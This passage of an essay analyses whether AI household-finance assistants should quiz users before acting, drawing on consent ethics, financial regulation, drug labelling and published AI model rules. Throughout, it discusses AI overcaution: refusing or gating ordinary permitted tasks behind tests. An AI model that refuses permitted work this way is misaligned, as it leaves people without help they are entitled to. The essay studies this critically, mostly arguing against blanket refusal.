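A reader's comment under PRIM&R's tribute questions the whole debate for treating misunderstanding as the volunteer's fault. The reader has reviewed consent forms that run to 18, 24 or even 32 pages, at a reading level above that of The Economist, and says volunteers have little or no chance of understanding them. If so, excluding people who fail a comprehension check would punish them for someone else's bad writing. An AI provider that writes both the terms and the quiz is open to the same complaint. But a volunteer who doesn't understand the study is just as exposed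 to its risks, whoever is to blame.

### Research, treatment and delegation

The best argument for strict exclusion from research is that a trial exposes people to risk partly for the benefit of future patients. Enrolling someone who doesn't realise this uses them for a purpose they haven't accepted. If researchers are unsure whether someone understands this, turning them away wrongs them only a little, because nobody is entitled to join a trial and a person who can't join can usually still get ordinary care.

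Medical treatment is meant to serve the patient, so refusing it does harm. It would be cruel for a hospital to refuse to set a broken leg until the patient passed a quiz. When patients can't decide for themselves, doctors look for someone who can decide for them. Even for patients who can decide, Miller and Wertheimer think it unreasonable to scrutinise consent closely when the treatment is low-risk and will save a life.

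People delegate too many kinds of tasks to assistants for any one of these comparisons to fit them all. Which one fits depends on whom the delegation serves and what the person would lose if the assistant refused.

| What the householder hands over | Whom it mainly serves | What a refusal costs | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying existing bills | The household | Late fees, and more stress for people who struggle with paperwork | Routine treatment |
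| Claiming a benefit before a deadline | The household | Possibly weeks of income | Urgent treatment |
| Switching suppliers, with a commission for the provider | The household and the provider | A dearer tariff | Treatment by a doctor with a financial interest |
| Moving savings into a three-year account | The household, if it can spare the money | Some interest | Elective surgery |
| Trying out an unfinished version of the assistant on real accounts | The provider and its future customers | Almost nothing | Research |

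Paasche-Orlow's rule fits the last row well. A provider that tests new software on somebody's bank account is running an experiment, and excluding people who don't understand that it's an experiment does them no harm. The rule fits the benefit claim worst, because the people who can't pass a quiz about the assistant may be the same people who can't fill in the form without help.

The three-year locked account is the most difficult case. It serves the household, as treatment serves a patient, but nobody needs it this week. A surgeon can reasonably postpone an elective operation until the patient understands what it involves, because waiting does little harm and the operation is hard to undo. An assistant can reasonably postpone opening the account for the same reasons. But if the patient never understands, the surgeon will eventually have to consider whether the operation is worth doing anyway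 and who else could agree to it.

A provider that earns commissions is acting partly for its own benefit, which makes a handover to it more like taking part in research. The provider would address this more directly by telling householders about the commission, or giving it up, than by testing them on it.

### An agent's freedom to decline

A provider could reply that refusing to help someone isn't paternalistic, because it doesn't interfere with them. An agency relationship needs the agreement of both sides. An accountant can turn down a client, and a neighbour can refuse to act as someone's attorney without giving a reason. Mill's stranger physically stops the walker from crossing the bridge, whereas an assistant that refuses leaves householders as free as they were before.

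Refusing to help someone can be paternalistic even when it doesn't interfere with what they do. Suppose you ask a friend with a van to help you move out. He might say no because his back hurts, which is simply declining. But if he refuses because he thinks you ought to stay with your husband, he is trying to run your life, even though he hasn't stopped you from leaving. An assistant that won't take over a householder's savings because the householder might regret it has a similar motive.

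Refusing may have a better motive than protecting people from bad decisions. A guest who hands back £500 that a very drunk host pressed on him does so because he thinks the host hasn't really given it to him, not to save the host from a mistake. Similarly, if a householder says "sort out my savings" and believes this is only a request for advice, an assistant that moved the money would be acting without permission. Holding back avoids wronging the householder, which is not paternalistic. This reasoning applies to check questions about what the householder is permitting, such as which payments the assistant can make alone and whether it can sign contracts. A question about whether savings can fall in value mostly concerns the householder's welfare, so refusing over a wrong answer to it needs the soft-paternalist defence.

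Providers also have less freedom than neighbours to decline. If a company advertises an assistant that handles household money, sells someone a year's subscription and then refuses to help because they got a question about fraud wrong, it has let its customer down in a way that a neighbour who declines to help has not.

The freedom to decline seems harmless mainly because the person can ask someone else. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, relies on this. OpenAI gives developers broad latitude to restrict the models in their products because it expects developers who restrict users too much to be less competitive in an open market.

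This protection disappears if every major assistant applies the same rule. Suppose three providers write their own checks, and each check wrongly fails 20% of competent householders. If the mistakes are independent, only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of competent householders fail all three. If the providers share one check and accept each other's results, 20% are refused by all three. Real mistakes would not be independent, because someone who is slow with numbers will struggle with every check, but three different checks still give people more chances than one.

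Human agents such as accountants decide separately, so they rarely all refuse the same task, whereas one AI model can serve millions of homes. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It observes that so many people send Claude messages that Claude's decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". It suggests that Claude imagine a thousand different users sending the same message and ask which response would be best for all of them. A model's refusal is therefore a rule about everyone in a similar position, and the company has to justify it as a rule.

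OpenAI expects AI to become a foundational technology comparable to basic internet infrastructure, and gives this as a reason to impose few rules that nobody can override. If that happens, a comprehension check shared by all AI companies would be like every electricity company quizzing customers about voltage before connecting them. People could still go without an assistant, but they would give up more by doing so as banks and suppliers came to expect customers to use one. An industry-wide refusal would then need the kind of justification a law needs. If the law required the refusal, the companies' freedom to decline would be irrelevant, and the objections to state restrictions would apply in full, including those based on the UN disability convention.

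### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their assistants

Both companies tell their models to respect users' choices, and their published rules are closer to warning people, as Mill proposed, than to testing them. Askell and colleagues recognise a user's right to make decisions within their own life. If someone chooses a legal but very dangerous activity, or a risky personal venture, Claude can express concern but should accept their decision. Claude should also avoid unnecessary warnings, condescension about people's ability to make informed decisions, and checking in more often than a simple task requires. An assistant that required a five-question test before paying a gas bill would commit several of these faults. Askell and colleagues add that being unhelpful is never automatically the safe choice.

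Other passages give Claude reason to be careful with the savings. Askell and colleagues don't want it to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even on request. They also hold it to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative, just as a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unprompted is more to blame than one who does so on the client's instructions. A householder who says "put my savings wherever they earn most" has given an instruction, but the assistant picks the account. If it picks one with a three-year lock-in, it is closer to the unprompted adviser than the instruction makes it seem. That is a good reason to describe the account and ask before using it, but it doesn't require the householder to pass a comprehension check.

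A company that builds a product on Claude has more freedom to require a comprehension check than Claude does. Claude should generally follow the company's restrictions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them, so a bank could probably require customers to take a quiz. Claude would still have to be willing to tell people what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere. When Claude declines on its own judgment, it should do so openly, as a conscientious objector, though it may keep its reasons private.

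OpenAI's 2025 rules describe the assistant as a tool and aim to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. The model should follow instructions except in specific categories, such as requests for self-harm instructions or help with violence, where it should refuse or limit its answer. To avoid paternalism, OpenAI prefers to write its rules as defaults that users can override, explicitly or implicitly. For agents, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a principle added in September 2025, under which the assistant works within an agreed scope, as a consultant would. The user must have agreed, explicitly or implicitly, to the permitted actions and costs. The assistant should disclose irreversible actions and prefer reversible ones.

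Someone could agree implicitly without understanding much. OpenAI has since revised the rules, but doesn't mention a comprehension test in its notes on the revisions. The December 2025 update added principles for users aged 13 to 17, which matches Mill's exception for children. The August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Both August changes are relevant to the householder who says that a computer can't lose their money.

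OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* says that the company wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". A mandatory check would make access depend on understanding, whereas OpenAI's products have so far relied on user approval. OpenAI's *Release notes* for November 2026 describe a ChatGPT wallet where users can add a payment card so that an agent can buy things for them. The user reviews and authorises each purchase. A test is less necessary when the agent has no standing authority to spend, but approving each purchase leaves the user with some of the work that the assistant was supposed to take over.

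The companies differ most in how far the model may act on its own judgement. Anthropic generally prefers judgement to fixed rules, so Claude might decide to ask one householder what would happen if the boiler broke. OpenAI relies on a ranking of whose instructions take priority, which gives its models less scope to resist a clear request. If the assistant had plainly explained the lock-in and the householder replied "fine, just do it", both companies' assistants would probably open the account, although Claude might ask once more because the money would be hard to get back.

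## What should follow a fail

The householder who answered three of the five questions correctly wanted help with bills, contracts and savings, but received none. Refusing all help is the harshest response to a fail, and financial regulators that already require knowledge tests rarely go that far.

### Warning people and letting them proceed

MiFID II, the European Union's main law on investment services, usually lets people buy an investment after they fail a check. Under Article 25, which ESMA publishes in its online rulebook, a bank or broker carrying out a customer's own order for a complex product must ask about the customer's knowledge and experience. If the product seems inappropriate, the firm must warn the customer, but it can use a standard text. If the customer doesn't answer, the firm must warn them that it can't judge whether the product is right for them. The article doesn't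 forbid the sale after either warning.

A household assistant could do much the same by telling the householder, "You said you could take this money out at any time, but it would be locked in for three years. Do you still want me to go ahead?" Anyone who had misunderstood would learn about the lock-in before the money moved, and the question would delay a person who had just tapped the wrong box by only a few seconds.

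The EU is stricter about large sums on crowdfunding platforms, where members of the public lend to small businesses or buy shares in them. Under Article 21 of *Regulation (EU) 2020/1503 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020), inexperienced investors take a knowledge test before investing. Those who fail are warned that they could lose everything they invest, but the platform may not stop them from investing. If a single investment exceeds €1,000 or 5% of their net worth, whichever is higher, they must prove that they understand it and its risks. The European Commission confirmed in a reply published by ESMA (2021) that the ban on stopping people doesn't cover these larger investments.

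Net worth here means a year's income after tax, plus savings and other assets that are easy to sell, minus a year's commitments such as rent. Someone with an income of €30,000, savings of €20,000 and commitments of €20,000 has a net worth of €30,000. If they fail the test, they can still lend a bakery €1,500, but to lend €1,600 they have to prove that they understand the risks. The limit applies to each project separately, so they could lend €1,500 to each of four bakeries without proving anything. A household assistant with a similar limit should apply it to the total it has moved, or it will have the same gap.

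The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/2114* (2022) fixes the wording of the warning shown to investors who fail the test of understanding, and forbids platforms from encouraging them to proceed. The warning stays on the screen until they click to confirm that they have received and understood it.

This approach makes most sense when customers have picked the product themselves. Under Article 25, a firm that gives advice or manages a customer's money has a more demanding duty to find out about the customer's finances, aims and ability to bear losses, so that it can recommend something suitable. An assistant that picks the savings account itself is more like a manager than a broker. If the householder doesn't understand the lock-in, the assistant can ask when they will need the money and choose an account to match.

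### How often people go ahead anyway

Most people seem to ignore these warnings. VEB's *Juridische zaken MiFID II*, an article by a Dutch investors' association, cites a 2016 survey by the AFM, the Dutch financial regulator. Of people who invest without advice, 59% said they note a warning and invest anyway, 34% look for more information but still invest, and 5% don't buy the product. In total, 93% go ahead, close to the figure of about 90% that two German sellers reported for turbo certificates. The AFM concluded from its own exploratory research that the test and its warning, in their existing form, gave investors limited protection.

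Warnings may still be useful despite these figures. Some of the 34% may have invested less after reading more, and some of those who ignored the warning may have already understood the product. But the test may miss some inexperienced investors. VEB suggests that those who resent being protected may claim to have traded shares often. The household's questions are harder to answer falsely because they have right answers.

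The design of the warning probably matters too. In 2017 the FCA reviewed 23 British firms that sold contracts for difference (CFDs), which are bets on price movements magnified by borrowing. A high proportion of customers who failed went on to trade where they could easily override the warning. The FCA recommended a compulsory cooling-off period, or a separate message that the customer has to answer before continuing. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Thematic inspection of appropriateness under MIFID II* (2020) also objects to warnings that present investing as the next logical step. It praises firms that require a senior manager's approval before a customer who failed can trade.

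None of these sources gives the share of people who proceed after a delay, but the data probably exist. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2017) requires investment firms to record each warning, whether the customer asked to go ahead, and whether the firm agreed. A household provider could keep the same records and also record whether the customer later needed the money.

The FCA's *Client take-on review in firms offering contract for difference (CFD) products* (2016) reminded firms that they must decide for themselves whether to carry out a transaction when a customer still wants it after a warning. The FCA also quotes ESMA's advice that the best practice for such products is not to let people proceed after a fail. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 3570386*, a British ombudsman criticised a firm for letting a customer, Mr B, open a CFD account by ticking a box next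 to the warning. The ombudsman thought the firm should have turned him away even if he had still wanted to go ahead.

A warning barely inconveniences competent people, and those who ignore it bear the losses. That seems fair if they understood it, but many may have clicked through it out of habit.

### Giving the assistant less authority

A fail can also reduce what the assistant may do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines five levels by the user's role. An operator plans and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the work with the agent, and a consultant gives it feedback and preferences while it does most of the work. An approver only signs off on important actions or helps the agent past an obstacle. An observer can only watch and, in an emergency, switch the agent off. The essay argues that developers can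 choose the level regardless of how capable the agent is.

*When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) describes a similar scale for purchases. It starts with an agent that fills the shopping cart and waits for the user's approval. The next kind renews subscriptions within a spending cap, and the ones after that sign for the user or chain several services together. Three steps might be enough for the household.

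| Step | What the assistant may do | What the householder must know first |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | Read the bills and prepare payments, which the householder sends | That nothing happens until they send it |
| Small reversible payments | Pay existing suppliers up to £50 a bill and £200 a month, where the household can get a mistaken payment back | The limits, and how to stop the assistant |
| Savings | Move money between accounts in the householder's name, including fixed-term ones | When they could get the money back, and whether it can lose value |

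Someone who fails the savings questions stays on the second step, where the assistant still pays the gas bill. To move up, they answer only the questions for the next step. Three months without complaints is a poor reason to promote someone automatically, because correct gas payments are evidence that the assistant is reliable but don't teach anyone what a fixed term is.

The first step has a drawback for the people most likely to fail. The widower who confuses his payment limit with his account balance would have to check every draft, which is the work he needed help with. He may also start approving drafts without reading them, a risk the essay raises for users who only approve. The essay distinguishes an agent's autonomy, how far it works without the user, from its agency, what it can do with the tools it has. The widower needs an assistant with high autonomy and low agency, one that pays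 the gas bill without asking and has no access to his savings. He should start on the second step if he knows its limits and how to stop the assistant, even if he would be bad at checking drafts.

The limits work best when someone other than the assistant enforces them. Rida describes how Europe's planned digital identity wallets could carry a statement that an agent may spend up to €100 on somebody's behalf. A shop could check this before accepting the order. This depends on how quickly governments and businesses adopt the wallets. The essay on autonomy proposes certificates, issued by an independent body, stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. Developers would have to renew them when an agent gets new tools. A certificate would describe the product, so a provider would still need to set limits for each household.

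The provider bears most of the cost of this approach because it has to build and maintain several versions of the same service. Householders who fail the check lose some interest on their savings but still get help with their bills.

### Bringing in another person

In supported decision-making, a person makes their own decision, and someone they trust helps them understand it, think it through and communicate it. Ireland's Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015, which came into operation in 2023, offers this to people whose capacity is in question or may soon be. A decision-making assistant gathers information, explains it and helps the person express what they want. Under the more formal co-decision-making agreement, the person and a trusted relative or friend make specified decisions jointly. The co-decision-maker must go along with the person's wishes unless serious harm is reasonably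 foreseeable, and must report to a public body, the Decision Support Service.

Most people who fail a quiz don't need a legal arrangement, but a provider could copy either model. Suppose the widower names his daughter as his helper. With support alone, she marks the date three years from now on a calendar and asks him what he would do if the car broke down before then. He then tells the assistant yes or no. With co-decision, the assistant pays the gas bill on his instruction alone, but opens a fixed-term account only if they both agree.

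The danger is that the daughter takes over. She may answer the questions while he nods, so a pass would show only that she understands the lock-in. She may honestly think he should spend less and leave more to his grandchildren. A few helpers steal, and an assistant that accepts instructions from both him and the daughter would make theft easier.

Some safeguards are easy to add. The assistant can ask the widower, on his own, what he wants the money for, both before and after the helper explains. It can let the helper block a transfer but not start one, and refuse any payment to the helper until someone independent has confirmed it. The power to block also needs limits, or the daughter could stop him paying for a holiday, and the Irish test of serious harm is a sensible one to use. None of this works if she holds his phone and types his answers, which an assistant can't reliably detect.

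Helpers are usually unpaid. A widower whose daughter helps him also has to show her his accounts, which he may dislike more than handling the bills himself. People with nobody to ask would need a volunteer or a paid adviser. Without one, an assistant that requires a helper would in effect refuse its most isolated customers.

### Testing the explanation on a sample

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects some manufacturers of nonprescription drugs to test whether the public understands the label, but customers don't have to take a test to buy painkillers. The FDA's 2010 guidance, *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products*, describes how to test a label.

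The manufacturer decides which messages matter most, for example that people with a certain illness shouldn't take the drug, and sets a target for how many readers must understand each one. It then recruits people who might buy the drug, including people with low literacy, and shows them the label. They answer questions about imaginary situations, such as whether a man with that illness should take it. If too many get a message wrong, the manufacturer rewrites the label and tests it again. The FDA has also run such tests itself, announcing in 2019 that it had tested a model label for naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, on more than 700 people.

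A household provider could test its explanation of the lock-in in the same way before launch. Suppose it wants at least 90% of customers to understand that they couldn't use the money for a new boiler next winter, and it tests the explanation on 400 people. If 92% answer correctly, the true share could plausibly be as low as 89%, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, so the explanation needs more work. If 93% answer correctly, the lower end is above 90% and the explanation narrowly passes.

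An average can hide poor comprehension among the people who most need a clear explanation. In England, 24% of adults have low skills. If only 65% of them understood an explanation but 98% of everyone else did, the overall rate would still be 90%. The provider should therefore recruit enough people with low skills to report their result separately, and set a target for them too.

A tested explanation spares customers the quiz and makes the provider responsible for bad writing, but it can't identify the individuals who misunderstand. If 10% of two million customers still don't know about the lock-in, that leaves 200,000 unidentified people. People may also read more carefully in a study than at home. Partly for this reason, the FDA distinguishes label studies from studies in which people decide whether a drug is right for them, and from trials of how they use it at home.

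An FDA rule published in December 2024 lets manufacturers sell some drugs without a prescription if each buyer meets an extra condition, such as completing an online questionnaire. The manufacturer has to explain why labelling alone can't ensure that people choose or use the drug properly, so individual checks are added only where a label isn't enough. Someone who doesn't meet the condition may still be able to get the drug on prescription from a doctor.

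The comparison with the household check is imperfect, since these questionnaires may ask about a buyer's blood pressure or other medicines as well as their understanding, but the order of steps is worth copying. Before it quizzes anyone, a provider should have to show that a tested explanation leaves too many people confused about the savings. People who fail should have another way to get the service.

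### Making providers prove that customers understand

In *Performance-Based Consumer Law* (2015), the American law professor Lauren Willis argues that rules about what firms must disclose often fail because firms control the advertising, website and sales talk around the disclosure, and can use them to confuse people. She proposes that regulators require firms to show that enough of their customers understand the important features of what they have bought. Independent testers would question a sample of the firm's actual customers, and the firm could choose how to meet the standard.

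For the household assistant, testers might contact 500 customers one month after they handed over their savings and ask each one when they could next withdraw the money. If only 70% knew, the provider would fail, but every customer would keep the service. The provider could then improve its explanation, stop advertising "savings on autopilot", or stop using locked accounts unless a customer asks for one. The last option might be the easiest way to meet the standard because it leaves less to explain.

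*Risky business* (2026), a review by Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, suggests why testing afterwards is useful. It found that most client questionnaires used by contract-for-difference (CFD) firms were flawed. Most of the firms relied too heavily on checks at sign-up and did little or nothing to monitor how customers fared later.

Willis's proposal also gives providers a bad incentive. A company judged on the share of its customers who understand can raise its score by using a strict quiz at sign-up to exclude those who don't. Regulators would have to count the people a provider turns away and check whether they are disproportionately old or low-skilled. A provider could also send customers the answers just before the testers call. And by the time a provider fails the test, some customers have already lost money, so the proposal also needs a limit on transfers or a right to compensation.

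### When refusal is worth its cost

A provider can compare the harm that refusal prevents with what it takes away. Refusal is worth its cost when:

(people stopped who would have been harmed × harm avoided) > (people stopped who would have gained × benefit lost) + (everyone tested × cost of the test)

The next table applies this to 1,000 users and two tasks, using illustrative numbers. In both cases, 200 people still fail after a second explanation. The test takes three minutes, which costs each person £1 at £20 an hour. The harm in the savings column is the cost of borrowing for an emergency while the money is locked up.

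| | Paying small existing bills | Control of savings |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped, would have been harmed | 10 | 20 |
| Harm avoided, per person | £15 | £1,500 |
| **Total harm avoided** | **£150** | **£30,000** |
| Stopped, would have gained | 190 | 180 |
| Benefit lost, per person | £40 | £100 |
| **Total benefit lost** | **£7,600** | **£18,000** |
| **Cost of testing 1,000 people** | **£1,000** | **£1,000** |
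| Net result of refusing | −£8,450 | +£11,000 |

For the bills, refusal does far more harm than good. That would reverse only if the assistant would have harmed at least 164 of the 200 people refused, and hardly anyone would sell an assistant that harmful.

The savings result is much less secure. Refusal is barely worthwhile if 14 of the 200 would have been harmed, and it isn't worthwhile if only 13 would. It also stops being worthwhile if the average harm falls from £1,500 to below £950. The cost of the test matters far less, since it would have to rise from £1 to £12 a person to cancel the gain. The result therefore depends mainly on how many people who fail would come to harm and how badly, which a quiz score doesn't measure.

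Real figures for that are scarce. The AFM's *Beleggingsgedrag* estimates that about 12% of Dutch people who invest without advice both invest unwisely, such as by trading too often, and probably depend on the money. If 12% of the 200 were harmed, that would be 24 people, enough to justify refusal. But the AFM estimated how many people are at risk, not how many are harmed, and it studied investors in general rather than people who had failed a test. Those investors also made their own decisions, and an assistant might not make the same mistakes.

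The number of fails affects how large the gain is more than whether there is one. The AFM also found that about 7% of the crowdfunding investors it studied failed the Dutch test. With 70 fails per 1,000, split in the same proportions as before, refusing delegation of the savings would still be the better choice, by £3,200.

The rule doesn't depend on whether customers understand what they are delegating. The Central Bank of Ireland found that 75% of more than 39,000 retail customers who traded contracts for difference (CFDs) in 2013 and 2014 lost money, and that their average loss was €6,900. With odds like these, the calculation could favour stopping people who pass the test as well as those who fail. A provider that doesn't want to overrule informed customers can leave CFDs out of what the assistant does by default and let people who want them trade elsewhere.

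### Comparing refusal with the alternatives

Refusing to handle savings gains £11,000 compared with letting everyone proceed, but that is a low standard. The assistant could instead move the savings of those who fail into easy-access accounts, which earn £70 of the £100 and never lock up the money. This would avoid the same £30,000 of harm, and the 20 people who would have been harmed would gain £70 each. The other 180 would lose only £30 each. After the cost of the test, the gain would be £25,000, more than twice the gain from refusal.

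A warning does badly if people respond as in the Dutch survey. If 5% of the 200 stop, and they are no more likely than the others to need the money, one person avoids a £1,500 loss and nine give up £100. After the cost of the test, the group is £400 worse off. But householders often know things that the assistant doesn't, such as the state of the boiler. If nine of the ten who stop would have been harmed, the gain is £12,400, slightly more than the gain from refusing all 200. A provider should therefore find out who stops after a warning, as well as how many.

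The length of the refusal also changes the result. The table assumes that people who fail lose a whole year's benefit. If the assistant refuses today, explains the lock-in again tomorrow and then goes ahead, the 180 people who would have gained lose about 27p each in interest, or £49 in total. Even a small chance of preventing a £1,500 loss justifies that. A short delay before an irreversible transfer is therefore easy to defend, even for people who have failed twice. Refusing indefinitely requires evidence about harm that providers mostly lack.

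The rule treats a pound as equally valuable to everyone, so it understates how much a refusal harms people on low incomes. It also applies only once the householder has given permission, so an assistant asked only for advice shouldn't move the savings, however good the expected return.
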